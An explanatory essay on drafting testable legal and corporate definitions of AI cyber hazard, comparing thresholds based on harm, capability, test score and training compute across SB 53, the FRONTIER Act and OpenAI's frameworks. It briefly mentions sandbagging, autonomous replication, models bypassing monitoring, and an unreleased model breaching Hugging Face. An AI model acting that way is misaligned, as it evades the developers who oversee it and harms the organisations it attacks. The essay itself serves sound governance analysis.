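# Testable definitions of AI cyber hazard: legal clarity, enforcement and understated risk

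## What a cyber hazard definition is and what depends on it

A cyber hazard definition is the wording in a law or company policy that determines when an AI model's hacking ability triggers a duty, a restriction or a penalty. Hacking ability here means finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving from machine to machine inside a network. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, which is one reason the wording is hard to get right.

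Developers, auditors and regulators have to apply that wording to particular models. A developer must decide before a release whether its own policy calls for extra safeguards. An auditor must decide whether the developer judged correctly, and a regulator may have to defend the same judgement in court. Inspecting the model does not help them much, because a language model is a very large collection of numbers whose abilities show only when somebody runs it on a task. This makes it appealing to tie the definition to testable tasks, which have fixed conditions and a success criterion that two competent testers would score alike.

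Definitions of cyber hazard appear in AI companies' published safety frameworks, in state laws such as California's SB 53, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in a 2026 US executive order. The definitions vary considerably in wording, and some don't mention a test.

### From definition to duty

All of these documents follow the same sequence. A definition sets out what counts as a hazard. Someone gathers evidence about a model, usually by testing it. Then someone, perhaps a different person, compares the evidence with the definition and makes a finding that triggers a duty.

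The American *Executive Order 14409* (2026) illustrates these links. It requires a group of agencies to build a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether each model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. A developer that takes part can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, so "duty" is a strong word for this last link. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

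Outsiders cannot follow this chain from its beginning. IAPS, a think tank, pointed out that the order does not specify which factors will decide whether a model is covered. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

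The chain is shorter inside a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body of the large AI developers, describes the process its member firms follow. A firm sets a *capability threshold*, the level of model ability at which its policy requires the firm to do more. It then assesses the model, determines whether the model has reached the threshold, and if so adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. The same organization can write the definition, collect the evidence and make the finding, and it also pays for any safeguards the finding requires.

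The least clearly defined step is going from evidence to a finding. The Forum's members agree that a single test will rarely be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and they recommend weighing several tests together with other evidence. They also concede that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite findings from identical results, and a definition tied to a test is an attempt to prevent that.

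### How a test turns ability into a score

The most common kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a type of hacking puzzle also used in human competitions. The player solves it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Suppose that testers set up a small web shop on an isolated computer and put a line of random characters in its customer database. The shop's search box has a common flaw. It puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types the right text can retrieve records that should be protected. The model gets a command line and the shop's address, and is told to find the hidden line within an hour. It succeeds if it produces the line, so a second tester who marks the same attempt will get the same result.

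*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used a marking rule of this kind. The researchers took 50 challenges from the testing firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared in a command the model issued, in the output of that command, or in the model's own text. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Those scores are now out of date, but evaluations still take this form. Anyone with the logs can check the score of 11, but the researchers' conclusion that the model lacked the offensive abilities they were worried about is a judgement. To derive that conclusion mechanically from the score, they would have needed a *pass mark*, a score fixed beforehand that counts as reaching the capability threshold.

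A pass mark relies on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. In this case, flags stand in for hacking ability, which in turn stands in for the harm somebody might do with it. The first proxy has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a challenge gives the model an explicit goal, whereas a real attacker works under ambiguous conditions, and that a model may succeed because its training data included a published solution. How well hacking ability indicates harm depends on factors such as how well the targets defend themselves and who has access to the model.

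Testers who want something closer to a real attack use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The model might have to map the network, steal a password from one machine, use it to gain wider privileges on another, and then reach a particular server. This tests planning and persistence, which short puzzles barely test. Ranges cost more to build, and the Forum warns that they may still be unrealistic in an important way because they have no defenders.

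On a puzzle or a range, the score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that can only answer in text will do worse than the same model with a command line, standard hacking software and permission to try a hundred times. The research group Palisade argues in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) that many earlier evaluations underestimated models for this reason. After one study reported poor performance, follow-up work would get much better results from the same model through accumulated know-how, extra effort or luck. Palisade responded by running competitions in which rival teams tried to get the best performance from AI on hacking challenges. Because results vary with elicitation, "The model solves 40 of these 50 challenges" is not testable until the definition also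 specifies the level of effort. The Forum reports that developers have no common practice on this, so their published results are hard to compare.

Tests also reach *saturation*, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. A law that uses a saturated test will cover every new model, and the regulator will learn nothing from the result.

### Rules, standards and the streetlight

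Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A *rule* fixes its content in advance, like a speed limit that a driver can check against the speedometer. A *standard* leaves somebody to judge its content in each case, as courts do when they ask whether a person took reasonable care. A pass mark on a specified test is a rule, while a phrase such as "significant uplift" (uplift is the help a model gives an attacker) is a standard.

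Several company frameworks use standards of this kind, which rely mainly on the words "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies that wrote them, admits that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much, which makes it difficult to compare firms consistently. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably identify or enforce a boundary defined by such words, and that the boundary may keep shifting as models improve.

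That seems right about the present wording, but standards can still be enforceable. Courts routinely enforce reasonable care because they have a long record of decided cases and expert witnesses who can describe ordinary practice. Cyber hazard has very little of either so far, so an official who tried to enforce "significant uplift" now would have little to support their case.

Rules have their own weakness, the *streetlight effect*, which is the habit of looking where measurement is easy instead of where the danger is. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, an undated talk abstract, applies the term to the practice of giving language models questionnaires about how they would behave, when the greater risk comes from AI agents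 that can act.

Hacking ability is easiest to test when success leaves a flag, as breaking into a server does. To test whether a model can talk an employee into giving up a password, testers must supply an employee, real or simulated, and decide what counts as persuasion. Developers do run phishing simulations, but the scoring is harder to agree on, so a drafter who wants certainty will be tempted to leave this kind of attack out of the definition. Jackson and colleagues describe a related gap with a different cause. They argue that company thresholds focus on spectacular feats, such as taking over a fully patched corporate network, and so risk missing gradual improvement in the ordinary techniques that attackers already use.

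Test-makers also limit what they cover, often for good reasons that a legislator would not share. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sets out the skills on which the firm thinks AI systems need testing, from reconnaissance to staying hidden after a break-in. It omits planning and orchestration. Irregular accepts that several threat scenarios depend on them, but they are not specific to cybersecurity, and the firm tracks them separately. It also leaves the use of human accomplices to other kinds of evaluation. These omissions are sensible for a testing company, but a statute that copied the list would exempt planning, orchestration and the use of human accomplices.

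The streetlight effect is dangerous in a legal definition because of what people infer from a low score. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, commonly rely on the premise that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot cause harm by using that capability. This premise may be quite strong when elicitation is thorough and the tasks are well chosen, but when nobody has tested for a skill, the absence of a result is no evidence either way.

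### Two errors and who pays for them

A boundary between hazardous and harmless models can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and cyber tests can contribute to either error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that cyber tests overstate ability when a model has trained on the test material and understate the risk when testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

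For a given test, moving the pass mark trades one error for the other. Lower it and fewer dangerous models slip through, but more harmless ones get caught. Where it should sit depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability, after all the evidence is in, that a model is dangerous. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a dangerous model and $R$ the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the better choice when

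$$pM > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+M}.$$

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as needlessly restricting a safe one, a regulator should restrict a model once it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad, the regulator should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. No hacking test can measure $M$ or $R$, so people who agree on every test result may still disagree about the pass mark, perhaps without realizing that they disagree about how bad each error is.

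When a definition misses a dangerous model, the people harmed are the victims of attacks, who had no part in testing the model or setting the threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. By November of that year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against government agencies and technology companies. These cases show who gets hurt, but neither shows that a definition failed, since a criminal can misuse a model that meets every legal test.

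When a hazard definition covers a harmless model, the developer faces delays, added safeguards and lost sales. Users can lose access, including defenders who wanted the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum observes that small organizations may lose access because they lack the staff to get through a strict vetting process. A restriction can also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that the order in effect shut the models down globally, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. The shutdown does not establish whether the models were harmless. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based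 on contested technical facts", which means that the users who lost access had no published test they could use to check the decision.

These harms fall on different people. A needless restriction loses the developer money immediately, while the harm from a missed hazard comes later, is hard to trace to any one model, and falls mostly on strangers. A company that writes its own threshold therefore has a reason to set it high, or to word it loosely enough that it can delay finding that a model has crossed it. An official who expects to be blamed for the next large attack has a reason to set the threshold low. Fixing the test and the pass mark in advance limits how far either can act on these incentives.

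The main argument for tying definitions to tests is that a developer can know before release whether its model meets the definition, an auditor can repeat the work, and a regulator can prove a breach without first having to argue about what "significant" means. Opponents answer that such a definition leaves out much of the danger: skills that nobody has learned to score, attackers who put in more effort than the testers did, and circumstances that make the same ability tolerable in one place and disastrous in another. Jackson and colleagues take both positions, asking for thresholds precise enough to measure while holding that capability tests alone give an incomplete picture of risk. These positions are compatible, but the drafter still has to decide how to treat a model that stays below every threshold and yet worries the people who tested it.

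## Choosing what the definition refers to: harm, capability, test score or computing power

A definition of cyber hazard can refer to the harm a model might cause, what the model can do, its score on a named test, or the computing power used to train it. These four options require very different evidence. Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Under a harm definition, an assessor has to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to deaths or losses of a given size. Under a capability definition, the assessor has to find out whether the model can break into networks like the hospital's. Under a test-score definition, someone only has to run the test and compare the result with the pass mark. A computing-power definition can be applied without running the model.

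Most real texts combine several of these reference points. California's SB 53 uses computing power to select the models it covers and harm to describe the risks developers should worry about. It also requires the largest developers to write their own capability thresholds. A vague reference point can do much more damage in one of these roles than in another.

### Harm

SB 53, enacted in September 2025, centers on "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. During that incident, the model must also do something on a short list, such as give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,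 or evade the control of its developer or user. Another item on the list covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, when the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight".

The oversight condition excludes much of the hacking that people worry about. A criminal who directs an AI agent through an extortion campaign is supervising it, so this item would not cover the campaign, however much it cost the victims. The Chinese espionage operation of 2025, in which people did a small part of the tactical work, is harder to classify because the statute provides no test for whether that amounts to meaningful oversight.

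SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "cyberattack", so an assessor has to decide whether the word includes secretly copying files or only attacks that damage something. Murder and theft don't raise this problem, because criminal law already defines them. SB 53 could have treated hacking the same way by referring to the existing offence of gaining unauthorized access to a computer.

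Two assessors would probably agree on how many people died in an incident but argue about whether the model "materially" contributed. Before an incident, they would have to agree on the probability of an event with few precedents, and honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. They would also have to check what other sources the attacker could use, since SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

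This vagueness does limited damage in SB 53 because the definition mostly determines what a document must cover. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The state does not set those thresholds, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The analysis also records that an earlier version defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and that this definition was merged into "catastrophic risk" when amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Those amendments removed what could have become a definition based on capability.

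New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal bill would displace much of these laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names all three as targets of the bill's preemption clause.

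The bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, text of July 2026), sponsored by Representative Obernolte. It keeps California's figures and most of California's wording, but it adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Together these changes extend the definition to attacks that a person directs, which SB 53's cyberattack item leaves out. If our hypothetical model wrote the code that a gang then used against the hospital, the gang's supervision would no longer exclude the case from the definition.

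The bill defines 22 terms, but not "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". An international treaty defines chemical weapons, but there is no settled definition of a cyber weapon. An exploit that a thief uses as a weapon is an ordinary tool for a security tester who has the owner's permission. The qualifier "not publicly available" doesn't narrow the term much, since code that a model writes for a particular target is new almost by definition. The harm figures would exclude most such cases, but only if the assessors can agree on how likely the harm is.

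The undefined terms have greater consequences here than in California. Trahan's office says the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A developer that violated the order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. An official defending such an order would need to show that what the model helped to build was a cyber weapon, but the bill provides no standard for deciding what counts as one.

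### Capability

Developers tend to define hazard by capability, which they can assess before anyone is harmed. One of the two cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is *High*, which a model meets if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do so by running entire operations autonomously against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.

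A model meets the *Critical* threshold if, with tools and without human help, it can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

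Parts of this wording are close to testable. Testers can check whether an exploit works, and a log of the session will show whether a person stepped in. But "many" has no number attached, and two security engineers could inspect the same machine and disagree about whether it is "reasonably hardened". *High* seems the looser of the two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls it "pretty vague" and objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model might greatly boost human hackers well before it automated their work, and a definition that requires automation would miss that period.

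OpenAI had to apply the *Critical* wording to a model called Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded from these results and from benchmark scores that Astra met the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable, given how many important machines run on such software, but another team could repeat both demonstrations and still question it, because the wording doesn't specify whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems.

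The Astra case also shows that a capability definition needs a standard of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis. By September, it believed that the model met the threshold. That finding required demonstrations, whereas the August one required strong preliminary results and a remaining doubt. If a statute applies when a model "has" a capability but doesn't say how to treat doubtful cases, a developer would be free to wait for demonstrations before acting.

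The framework's wording may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would update the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way in August.

One cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 covered models that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. This is hard to apply because somebody has to establish what such an attack costs without the model, and attackers don't disclose their costs. The September 2025 revision replaced the number with a requirement that the model provide enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, which moved the threshold back towards a definition based on harm.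 Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, had no formal threshold for cyber operations and listed them among the capabilities the company would continue to study. The same hacking skills in a model could therefore trigger a formal duty at one company and further research at another.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a testable capability definition. Its broad entry for cyber offence covers the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. But the code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, a signatory may use other criteria.

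OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both SB 53 and the European code, shows how a developer can meet that requirement. It sets out three tiers for cyber offence and calls them "measurable thresholds". In Tier 1, the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. In Tier 2, it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks described under *High*. Tier 3 repeats the *Critical* wording. No tier contains a number, and "substantial" is no more precise than "significant" in other company frameworks. The examples are also uneven. One for Tier 1 is a request for publicly documented exploit information, which is a user's action rather than a model's capability. The tiers are measurable in the sense that evidence bears on them, but two assessors with the same evidence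 could place a model in different tiers.

OpenAI's two frameworks also show how loosely capability relates to harm. The Preparedness Framework covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, as its legal purpose requires. The financial figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, yet the company uses nearly the same descriptions of hacking ability for both. One level of ability may make both sizes of disaster possible. It seems at least as likely that nobody knows how to translate a number of deaths into a description of hacking skill. If so, a legislature that changes the harm figure should not expect the capability threshold to change too.

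### What counts as measurable

Measurability is one of the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers get a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a capability becomes a *tracked category* only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the harm must be severe by the framework's own figures. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of around 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the risk must be measurable, so OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

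Cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement met all five. Five other areas went into a second tier of *research categories*:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, spreads and gathers resources by itself
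- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Difficulty of measurement explains only some of these placements. OpenAI writes that research categories either need more work before it can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication into the research categories because it did not think their threat models were mature enough. It put nuclear capabilities there largely because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, even though it expects nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, and it pointed to its other policies on political manipulation.

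The company tests every covered release for tracked categories and must have safeguards in place once a model crosses a threshold. A research category gets further study and, in most cases, a looser "potential response". Long-range autonomy is a research category, but its entry uses a cyberattack as the example and includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering, such as tricking an employee into handing over a password, is the kind of attack that testers find hardest to score, and it is named in this research category but not in the cybersecurity thresholds.

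The second tier does have some effect, because a measurable danger can prompt attention to a less measurable one. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, the potential response for long-range autonomy is a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI also warns in the cybersecurity entry that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy could bypass the company's own monitoring.

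The Frontier Governance Framework has a similar gap, with no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that these risks are often better handled by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That is a fair argument about influence campaigns, which depend on what people do with a model over weeks. But without tiers, the company has not fixed in advance the point at which a model becomes too manipulative to release. It is sensible to require that a risk be measurable before setting a test for it, but if developers have duties only for measurable risks, they benefit from not learning how to measure the others.

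### Test score

A definition can avoid words like "substantial" by naming a test and a pass mark. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, comes close to this in its risk reports, which use early-warning thresholds called yellow lines and higher thresholds, called red lines, for risks it considers intolerable. Its first such report, in July 2025, found that none of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. A reader who accepts the test can check that finding against the scores, but can't use the scores to determine whether the line is in the right place.

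OpenAI uses scores in a similar way, but they affect the decision less directly. Before release, every covered model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance set in advance that indicate the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. Two assessors should agree on whether a model passed an indicative threshold, but they may disagree on what to conclude from that result.

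OpenAI also treats high and low scores differently. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. This makes sense if the tests cover skills that any dangerous model would need, since a model with those skills may still lack others. But OpenAI also states that what testers draw out of a model is a lower bound on its ability, so its true ability may be higher than its score suggests. A low score can therefore rule out danger only if it is below the threshold by some margin, and a drafter who uses scores this way has to say how large that margin is.

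A test score also depends on how the model is configured. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, on the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get. The published Astra results came from the version with special access for security work, and OpenAI noted that they did not reflect the default product. If a statute referred to "the model's score" without naming the configuration, a developer could submit the cautious public version's score while a regulator insisted on the unrestricted version's, and both scores would fit the statute's wording.

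Naming a particular benchmark in a law also makes it hard to replace that benchmark if its scores become unreliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the company's previous model, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The replacement was sensible, but if a law had named ExploitBench, the new test would have had no legal standing until the law was amended. An assessor would have had to rely on the original score, which might have reflected exposure to the test material in training.

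### Computing power

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use computing power to decide which models they cover. A *frontier model* is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, $10^{25}$.

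An assessor with the training records can estimate the count with a multiplication. Suppose a developer uses 25,000 chips, each of which performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Together they perform $10^{19}$ operations a second and reach the line after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{19}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 116 days. The developer can do this sum before training begins. Two auditors might differ slightly over how busy the chips were, but they would seldom disagree about which side of the line a model is on.

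SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model", the most checkable in the statute, and those of the two developer categories every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The review does not include "catastrophic risk", so California has no process for keeping its least checkable definition up to date.

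The amount of computing power used to train a model is harder for outsiders to verify than its reputation suggests, because developers usually keep it secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people outside the company had generally overestimated the computing power behind its models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A regulator that relied on public estimates could make the same mistake, as could a journalist or a rival, but an auditor with access to the developer's records would not.

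The more serious weakness is that the threshold no longer picks out the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that the company used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that in many cases the company used "considerably less", and cites a clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run. SB 53 counts that later training too, so a difference in counting cannot explain the exemption. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. If they are, SB 53 covers them but does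 not require a transparency report for many of the others.

Better training methods explain how this happened. If a given level of ability takes $C_0$ operations today and methods become $g$ times as efficient each year, then after $t$ years the same ability takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}.$$

Even if efficiency only doubles each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations now could be matched in two years with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. Increasingly capable models would then fall below a fixed computing threshold, and a legislature that wants to keep covering the same level of ability would have to lower the threshold.

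The FRONTIER Act does the opposite. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The same subsection directs the official to set the threshold where it will best cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Every two years, the official must decide whether an increase is warranted. If the official found that dangerous models now need less computing power, only Congress could lower the threshold.

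One reason to raise the computing line is that, as chips get cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed line with models well behind the best, and the law would burden them for little benefit. But the bill already limits its heavier duties to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its heaviest duties to those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion. The power to raise the line therefore protects small developers only from relatively light duties. The bill gives no power to lower the line, so a large developer's most dangerous model could fall below it and be exempt from all the duties.

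California's law favours neither direction, but no official can change which developers it covers. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General do so by regulation. The amendments that narrowed the bill replaced this power with the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

Anthropic wants a lower computing-power threshold. IT之家 reports that the company called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended $10^{25}$ since June 2026. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. He also argued that relying on the threshold alone had kept the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out that breach, so he is describing a competitor's incident. But his broader recommendation,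 that regulators consider what models can do as well as the size of a training run, would be inconvenient for his own company.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would keep it useful for longer, perhaps much longer, but more efficient training would gradually make the new figure outdated too. The lower threshold would also cover more models that are no good at hacking, since computing power measures how much computation went into a model and not what the developer taught it. Developers have begun to discuss *pretraining loss*, a measure that does reflect better methods. It scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Models learn to write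 code, among other things, during that stage, so this is a large omission for a definition of cyber hazard.

Computing power is still useful for deciding which models to test. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal computing thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework applies to any new release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, whatever the size of the training run. A law could similarly require a test for every model above a low computing threshold without treating all of them as hazardous.

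### The four anchors compared

| Anchor | Example | What an assessor must prove | Would two assessors agree? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | SB 53: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | That the risk is foreseeable and material, and that the model would materially contribute | Often on the toll after an incident; rarely on the risk beforehand | Key terms such as "cyberattack" and "cyber weapon" have no definition |
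| Capability | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | That the model can do what the wording describes, or that nobody can rule it out | Usually on a single demonstration; less often on "many" or "reasonably hardened" | The final step is a judgement, often the developer's own |
| Test score | OpenAI's indicative thresholds; the Shanghai yellow lines | That the model reached the pass mark in a stated configuration | Yes, if the definition fixes the configuration and the effort | Benchmarks age quickly, and skills without a test don't count |
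| Computing power | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act: more than $10^{26}$ operations | How many operations the developer used in training | Yes, with access to the training records | Efficient training puts capable models below the line |

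## What the law needs from a definition: notice, proof and equal treatment

Supporters of measurable definitions want developers to have notice of their duties, regulators to be able to prove a breach, and equally dangerous models to be treated the same way. Legal scholars and courts dealt with these needs long before AI, and they often ask for less precision than those supporters suggest.

### When a precise rule pays for itself

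The best-known economic argument comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow expects rules usually to cost more to write, because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance, and standards to cost more to interpret and apply. Writing is paid for once and application in every case, so a rule is better value when there are many cases.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a cyber test costs $6 million more to write than a phrase like "significant uplift", because somebody has to build the tasks, try them out and justify a pass mark. Suppose it then saves $0.4 million in experts' and lawyers' fees for each model. If $F$ is the extra cost of writing and $s$ is the saving per model, in millions of dollars, the rule breaks even at

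$$n = \frac{F}{s} = \frac{6}{0.4} = 15\ \text{models}.$$

The rule pays for itself after 15 cases. A driving-licence office handles that many in a morning, but only a few frontier models appear each year. A regulator that assesses five a year would need three years to recover the cost, and a hacking test may not last that long before models score near its maximum. A test that lasted 18 months would cover seven or eight models and save about $3 million, half of what it cost, so on these numbers the standard is cheaper.

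That count may be too low, since regulators aren't the only ones who apply a definition. A developer may check several versions of a model during training, and an auditor may repeat those checks. Replacement tests should also be cheaper than the first one. If an update costs $1.5 million, it pays for itself by the fourth model.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of uncertainty before a ruling. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that when a law's scope is uncertain, some companies do more than it requires out of caution, while others unintentionally do too little and are punished. The public gets less protection and more litigation. If this uncertainty costs $u$ = $0.8 million per model, the break-even point falls to $6/(0.4+0.8)$, or 5 models. For a popular model, $u$ could be much larger. A few weeks' delay might cost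 the developer tens of millions of dollars, although some of that money would go to competitors and would not be lost to society.

On the other side, a rigid test may make more mistakes than a careful official. Let $e$ be the cost of those extra mistakes per model. The rule is then worth writing when

$$n\,(s + u - e) > F.$$

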